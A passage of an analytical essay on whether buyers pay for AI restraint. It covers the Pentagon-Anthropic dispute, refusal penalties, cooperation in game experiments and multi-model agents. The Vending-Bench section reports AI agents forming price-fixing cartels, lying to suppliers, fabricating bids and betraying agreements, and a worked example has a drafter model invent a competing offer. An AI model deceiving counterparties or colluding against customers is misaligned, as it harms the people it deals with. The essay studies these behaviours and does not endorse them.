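Hegseth's announcement barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside military work. The California court later ruled this ban unlawful. After court decisions in the spring, contractors couldn't use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. Some may still decide that keeping two sets of tools is too much trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys suggest that contractors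 assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An ordinary buyer can't cause losses that large. If the design firm drops Claude because Claude won't bluff, Anthropic loses the firm's $10 a month, and the firm's suppliers can keep using any model they like.

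There is little sign that developers outside the defence business followed the Pentagon. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway, which probably has few defence contractors as customers, stayed between about 61 and 65 percent from April to August. Those figures begin after the ban, so an earlier drop is possible.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect trained defaults as well as contracts. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it denies the user some function. The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had responded to the Pentagon's fears by saying that it couldn't access a model once the military was running it. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon can't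 keep using old ones.

On that reading, the federal government might exclude a provider for building restraint into a model, even if the contract contained no limits. Henderson thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A government that used the law this way could weaken restraint in the models it buys from any provider, regardless of switching costs. The ruling doesn't give private buyers this power.

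The landlord's case also differs from the Pentagon's because it involves a default rather than a contractual limit. A buyer can ignore a contractual limit if the provider can't check compliance. A default affects what the model writes, so it works without the buyer's cooperation, though the buyer may be able to switch it off with an instruction. The Pentagon also wasn't in a social dilemma with the Americans whom the surveillance limit protected, since it gained no known advantage over them that other agencies would have had to match.

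### The consumers who moved to Claude

Consumers quickly reacted in the opposite direction. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days. The table shows daily changes in US use.

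| Change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Claude's daily downloads roughly doubled in two days (1.37 × 1.51 = 2.07). On 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. Some of the new users paid, since revenue from in-app purchases grew by 28 percent on the Friday and another 25 percent on the Saturday.

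The effect on ChatGPT was much smaller than the uninstall figure suggests. Lee gives rates of change but not numbers of people, so a quadrupling of uninstalls from a low base may still involve only a small share of users. ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 17 percent over the weekend but were only 2 percent below the previous week, so most of the drop was probably an ordinary weekend lull. Worldwide, its daily users rose by 3 percent on the Monday.

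ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times Claude's. Claude's daily users in the United States grew by 12 percent on the Friday and, with the two later increases in the table, by about 27 percent over three days. If the ratio of 60 to 1 holds in the United States, that gain equals about 0.45 percent of ChatGPT's audience there (27 ÷ 60).

The dispute doesn't explain all of Claude's rise either. The app ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January and first on 28 February. It gained only a little over 20 of those places after 22 February, so most of the climb happened before Hegseth set his deadline. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also gained more downloads than usual that weekend.

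Lee's figures stop on 3 March, too early to show whether the new users stayed. Tunguz estimates that most models on OpenRouter lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within a month. If Claude had lost the same proportion of its extra users, its 27 percent gain would have shrunk to between 8 and 11 percent by April. This is only a rough estimate, because app users may behave differently from developers.

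The change in OpenAI's terms may have mattered more than the downloads. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on 27 February that he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI then accepted the Pentagon's terms, and added limits on surveillance after public and internal protests. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Altman admitted "we shouldn't have rushed" the deal and planned to amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens.

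The Pentagon pushed out Anthropic over its restrictions, and its replacement, OpenAI, soon adopted a version of one of those restrictions. This is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom. But it isn't clear how much customers contributed, because staff can put pressure on a provider even if no customer leaves. OpenAI has to keep its researchers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

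These consumers gave up very little. Claude's limits on military use didn't make the app less useful for planning a holiday, so their *k* was close to zero. Switching was also easy, because Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memory from other assistants. Their reaction suggests that *w*, what a buyer would pay for the restraint itself, is above zero for some people, but it doesn't show how they would feel about an agent that left them paying $500 a month more in rent.

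### What people will pay for restraint

Shopping experiments come closer to measuring that, because shoppers pay for their principles with their own money. In *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira compared sales of coffee with a Fair Trade label and the same coffee with a neutral label in a US grocery chain. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two most popular coffees by almost 10 percent. With the label still on, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8 percent price increase, while sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 percent after a 9 percent increase.

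Most of the people willing to pay a premium were already buying the expensive coffee. Anthropic's customers also pay well above the average price per token, which suggests that some of them would tolerate a small cost. But an 8 percent premium on the lease agent's $10 monthly model bill is only 80 cents. Even the $44 a month implied by Bartling and Weber's laboratory market is far below the $400 that honest negotiation cost the firm in the logit example.

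The shoppers could also read on the bag that their purchase helped farmers, while developers on a gateway see no such label. Companies may behave differently from shoppers, because a purchasing manager who spends extra on considerate agents has to justify it to someone else.

### Refusals in everyday use

Many buyers will have a model refuse a request, though most will never argue with a provider over surveillance. Stefan Pasch studied reactions to refusals in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), using nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that people had voted on. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, made because a request might be harmful, from technical ones, where the stated reason is a lack of ability or information.

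Ethical refusals won significantly less often than technical refusals, and less often than ordinary answers. So people minded going without an answer, and minded it more when the model gave a moral reason. The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive requests, such as those involving illegal content, and for refusals with a detailed explanation that addressed the particular request.

Such votes may explain why two of Ong and colleagues' routers, trained mainly on Chatbot Arena data, sent nearly all harmful requests to the model that complied. In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B rated ethical refusals more favourably than people did. A router trained on AI judgments might therefore send more requests to careful models than one trained on its users' judgments.

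A vote against a model's refusal doesn't mean the voter will stop using the model. Voting is free, and voters see a rival's answer beside the refusal, whereas a firm that uses only one model doesn't. Someone who votes against a refusal may still keep using the same model because it writes better code. The votes do suggest that refusals make people think less of a model's quality, and a provider whose model refuses harmless requests would suffer most.

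The lease agent's restraint is harder to notice than a refusal. Voters in Chatbot Arena would judge the agent's honest email to the landlord as an ordinary answer and might well prefer it.

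## Whether changing the model changes how an agent treats others

A firm that switches models to save money can accidentally start treating its landlord worse, but not if every provider's model would send him much the same email. And if aggressive agents earn no more than considerate ones, a firm that cares only about money has no reason to look for an aggressive one.

### The same game with different models

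Researchers look for differences between models by giving them the same social dilemma and instructions. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the lease game. Models from OpenAI and Google played each other and ten fixed strategies, and a Claude model joined them in the last tournament. Identical prompts instructed each model to maximise its total score and stated the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 percent.

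That chance determines whether selfishness earns a player more points. One of the fixed strategies, grim trigger, cooperates until its opponent first defects and then defects for the rest of the match. The table gives the points a player can expect against grim trigger, ignoring the study's limit of 30 rounds.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
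|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Cooperation earns more whenever that chance is below 50 percent. A firm that expects to rent from the same landlord for years matches the first row, while one that is moving out and arguing over its deposit is closer to the last.

In tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents, and in one tournament Gemini drove out all but one of its rivals, including OpenAI's agent. Claude was the quickest to resume cooperating after a betrayal but still did better than OpenAI's model when the two met, so a forgiving agent doesn't necessarily lose. However, the researchers ran each tournament only once and used small models such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku,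 which providers have long since replaced.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players were told this. The prompts labelled the options with random letters so that the word "cooperate" couldn't influence a model's choice. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in social dilemmas, both overall and by the opponent's previous move.

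| Model | Opponents | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed strategies and other models | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fixed strategies and other models | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Fixed strategies and other models | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
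| GPT-5 Nano | Fixed strategies and other models | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play once, according to the reviews Affonso cites.

The paper's headline result is a 48-fold gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano. This compares Anthropic's flagship with OpenAI's smallest model, and the two faced different opponents. Opponents matter because a Claude model mostly stops cooperating when it meets a defector. But the gap is just as wide when the opponent has just cooperated (93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 percent for GPT-5 Nano), so the difference in opponents can't explain it.

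The gap is much smaller among the flagships. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 about one and a half times as often. The widest differences are among the cheap models, which a router set to save money will choose most often. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Nano almost never did.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can behave differently at the end of a relationship. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 percent of games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none in the tenth and last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of games in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Someone who had dealt with either agent for years might therefore see the difference only at the end, such as when a lease finishes and the deposit is due back.

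A change of model can also affect outsiders in tasks more realistic than games with points. Affonso cites an experiment by Allouah and colleagues on AI shopping agents, in which one Fitbit tracker accounted for 45 percent of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping and 6 percent when GPT-5.1 did. Switching from the first model to the second would lose Fitbit most of those sales, even if nobody intended to harm the company.

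### Changes from one version to the next

GPT-4o mini was more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both the 2025 tournaments and Affonso's games, where it cooperated 50 percent of the time and Gemini 28.5 percent. This difference depended on the model version rather than the company, because later versions reversed it. Cooperation by OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o to 38.5 percent with GPT-4.1 and 6 percent with GPT-5, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent with version 2.0 to 57 percent with version 3.

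In Affonso's paper, defection rises from 49.7 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 percent with GPT-5 Mini, which is not quite double, while cooperation falls to an eighth of its former level. These rates don't support Affonso's warning that a firm upgrading from the first model to the second would get an agent that defects 33 times as often, but the change is still large for a firm that thought it was installing an update.

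Anthropic's four frontier models varied less, all falling between 69 and 71.5 percent, and they also reasoned about their moves in similar ways. When Affonso left Anthropic out of the comparison of reasoning, models from the same provider were no more alike than models from different ones. The paper's claim that the provider is the best predictor of cooperation therefore depends heavily on Anthropic. For OpenAI and Google models, a landlord would learn more from the version number than from the provider.

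Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 4.5 cooperated only about 40 percent of the time. Part of the 30-point gap may be due to its opponents, because Haiku played against other models as well as fixed strategies, and some of those models hardly ever cooperated. If much of the gap comes from Haiku itself, a firm that saves money by switching to a cheaper Anthropic model, as many of Vercel's customers did, also changes how its agent treats people.

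People other than the provider can modify an open-weight model. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that variants of related models with altered alignment training produced systematically different group behaviour in a repeated dilemma. Two hosts could therefore offer models with nearly identical names that behave differently towards others.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents a dollar each and had them play 16 rounds. In each round, an agent could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents, and might then be offered the chance to drop or add a connection. With neutral instructions, agents cooperated 65 percent of the time. Telling them to maximise society's wealth raised this to 93 percent. Even telling them to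 maximise their own wealth raised it to 89 percent, perhaps because neighbours could cut off an agent that gave nothing.

The four models tested were small and open-weight, and a larger one might respond less to a change of wording. Still, a few words produced a 28-point gain, which is about the size of the gap between Haiku and Opus. A firm that wants a considerate agent can write an instruction for this once and reuse it when it changes models.

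A firm that wants a ruthless agent can do the same. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents went along with 79 to 98 percent of requests to be dishonest, compared with 42 percent for human agents. If most models will bluff when told to, a model's default behavior matters mainly when the firm hasn't specified how the agent should act.

### What aggression earns in a negotiation

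The buyer has less reason to want a ruthless agent in bargaining experiments than in the lease game. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition in which entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on dominance, and the researchers scored warmth in a similar way. Warmth was a crucial factor in success. Dominant agents got more for themselves in the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes.

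An agent can have both qualities. For example, it can thank the landlord for his patience and still refuse to pay more than $4,000 a month. Neither quality is the same as honesty, though. The competition also varied the instructions rather than the provider, so it mostly shows that a buyer can get a tougher agent without switching providers.

How much a buyer loses when an agent bargains too warmly depends on how often a tougher agent would fail to reach a deal. Suppose a tough agent saves the firm $330 a month when it succeeds, and a warm one saves $300. If the warm agent closes 90 percent of its deals and the tough one 80 percent, the warm one saves more on average ($270 against $264). If both close 90 percent, the firm loses $27 a month by using the warm one, far less than the $400 in the logit example.

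Affonso concludes that cooperation and tough bargaining are unrelated, because models that cooperated more didn't demand less when dividing a sum of money. Across models, demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the sum. But Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models, the most cooperative group, asked for 32 to 41 percent in one of these games, and that OpenAI's newest models ask for more. In that game, both players name a share, and neither gets anything if the shares add up to more than the whole. An agent that asks for 35 percent when it could safely have asked for 50 gives up $150 of every $1,000. So a considerate model may sometimes bargain less hard, even if the link is weak.

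### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a longer and messier test called Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial, and each model's score is an average over five runs. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. The goal is to end up with as much money as possible.

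The results so far come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and from reports by Futurism, Blockchain.News, Vending Times and TechRepublic.

| Claude model, 2026 | Reported conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Formed a price-fixing cartel | Just over $8,000 on average from a $500 start, against just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro |
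| Opus 4.7, April | Lied to suppliers and denied refunds | Lost the Arena to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics |
| Opus 4.8, May | Some price-fixing, but no deception that Andon Labs could find | Lost the Arena to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5, June | Lied to a supplier and started every cartel in its Arena runs | Lost the Arena to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5, July | Fabricated supplier bids | Highest average balance, $11,182 |

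(The description of GPT-5.5's tactics comes from Sam Altman, who was promoting OpenAI's model, but Andon Labs also found that GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices.)

GPT-5.5 beat two Claude models that lied and one that apparently didn't, so deception was evidently not required to win in the spring. It didn't guarantee a win in June either, when Fable 5 lied and came last. Opus 5 fabricated bids and set a record, but the models differ in general ability, so the table can't show how much it gained from the false bids.

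Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 comes closest to separating the effects of skill and ruthlessness, since Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned much less. Most of Opus 4.8's problems were unrelated to its better behavior. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine nearly empty, and kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped. It also did much better when set to reason for less time, probably because it then lost less of its memory of earlier events. It is harder to tell whether scruples explain its weaker haggling, because Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted but was also willing to lie to them.

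A clean test would run the same model against the same suppliers with and without a ban on deception, but none of these results comes from such a test.

Fable 5 told the lie from the lease example, claiming to a supplier that "a competing distributor" had quoted a lower price. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest with the other side in a negotiation, so the model's conduct can differ from the published default when its instructions are about money. That difference also varied between versions. Andon Labs found deception in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, none in Opus 4.8, and then more in Fable 5, all within about four months. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, although a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

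The models often knew they were in a simulation, which is some reassurance about how they would treat a real landlord or supplier. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. A model that thinks this way might treat a real supplier better, but it might also mistake that supplier for a simulated one.

Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in this test but was the most cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's games. Part of the reason is that Vending-Bench tells the model to make money. The other part is that cooperation helps different people in the two settings. In a two-player game, a cooperative move helps the only other player. When agents running vending machines fix prices, they cooperate with each other at their customers' expense, and GPT-5.5 was considerate to customers when it refused to join. A high cooperation rate in the prisoner's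 dilemma is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats people outside the game.

### One betrayal and a year of dealings

Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the summer's Arena runs. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

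Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest drink, so a machine that charges a cent less than the others can win nearly all the sales. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day. If all keep to the agreement, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents, or $19.50 a day. If Sol undercuts the others by a cent, it could sell all 90 at a profit of 64 cents and make $57.60, a gain of $38.10 on the first day. If the others then cut their prices and everyone ends up at $1.60, each machine makes only $3 a day. That is $16.50 a day less than Sol made under the agreement, so the price war wipes out its first-day gain by the third day.

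With these invented numbers, the betrayal is profitable only if rivals are slow to notice or the season is nearly over. The reasoning is the same as in the grim-trigger table, except that here customers benefit from the betrayal because they pay $1.60 instead of $2.15.

For the design firm, the comparison depends on what the landlord can discover. He notices a rude or stubborn agent at once and can respond in the next email. He may never discover that the agent invented a competing offer, and if he doesn't, repeated dealings give the firm little reason to avoid the lie. The experiments with rounds and visible moves all make betrayal obvious, so they probably understate how much an agent can gain from a well-hidden lie.

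### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in the company's San Francisco office in which AI agents traded employees' real possessions. Each of 69 employees got $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals over Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone. In the version whose trades people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

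Three of the four versions of the market were run only for research. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5, which let the researchers measure what a better model is worth. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. Items sold for about $20 on average, so a better model was worth roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

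Aggressive instructions made much less difference to prices. Some employees told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball", while others wanted their colleagues to think well of them. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than the others, which could also be due to chance.

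Opus 4.5, which got better prices, is also about 30 points more cooperative than the other model in Affonso's games. This suggests that its advantage on price came from skill. In this market, a buyer who only wanted to save money would have done better to pay for a stronger model than to ask for a meaner one.

People didn't notice the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which is close to chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. If buyers can't tell that a weak negotiator has cost them an eighth of the price, they are unlikely to notice money lost because their agent was honest.

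The trial has limits. Everyone worked for the same company and would see each other the next day, every agent was a Claude model, and the aggressive instructions weren't randomly assigned. Lowballing is also fair play, and the trial didn't test whether an agent could get a better price by inventing a competing offer, the tactic that stood to gain the firm $500 a month. The results suggest that the private cost of restraint is small when restraint means courtesy, but they are much weaker evidence about the cost of honesty when a lie would have worked.

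### When one model plans and another writes

An agent built from several models doesn't have a single default. When one model plans and a cheaper one carries out the steps, the cheaper model gets only the task information that the software passes along. The template for the cheaper model in *E³-Orch* (2026) includes the overall task "for context only", the results of earlier steps, and one sub-task, with an instruction to attempt nothing else.

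Suppose the firm asks its lease agent to get $500 a month off the rent. The planner considers inventing a competing offer and decides against it. It then writes a plan: find rents for similar offices, pick the three cheapest, and write the landlord a persuasive email asking for the reduction. The drafter, a small model from another provider, receives the last step, the goal and the three rents. The planner's decision not to mislead appears only in its reasoning, which the template doesn't pass on. The drafter's email falsely claims that another landlord has offered the firm the same amount of space for $500 less.

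The planner can do better by putting its decision into the plan. The rates below are invented, and the last row assumes the planner reads each draft and catches four out of five false claims.

| What the planner does | Emails with a false claim | Chance of at least one in five emails |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a persuasive email | 10% | 41% |
| Also forbids claims the firm can't support | 2% | 10% |
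| Also reads each draft before it goes out | 0.4% | 2% |

At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, checking a draft email with 2,500 tokens of background and writing a 100-token verdict costs about a cent.

An honest drafter offers less protection against a dishonest planner. If the planner instructs it to tell the landlord about a competing offer of $500 less, the drafter has no information showing that the offer doesn't exist, so its honest default gives it no reason to object. The landlord gets an honest email only if both models behave well or something checks the email against the firm's records.

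Very few experiments have tested whether changing an agent's model changes how it treats others. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) studies the gap between plans and actions, but by default it keeps the same model when it compares ways of carrying out a plan. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) connects behaviour in games with how well a team does its work, not with how the team treats outsiders. Fardnia and colleagues mixed models, but as separate players in one group. The models' behaviour mostly stayed the same in mixed groups. Mistral cooperated at least 94 percent of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3 at most 37 percent, close to their rates among copies of themselves. Google's Gemma 3 changed more. In one type of network, it cooperated 44 percent of the time in mixed groups but only 19 percent among copies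 of itself.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark, is the closest thing to a test of the lease agent. In it, a lead model consulted four helpers, one of which had a planted harmful goal. A safer answer was available in 84 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25 percent. A planner that reads the drafter's emails will therefore protect the landlord only if the framework holds each email until the planner approves it.
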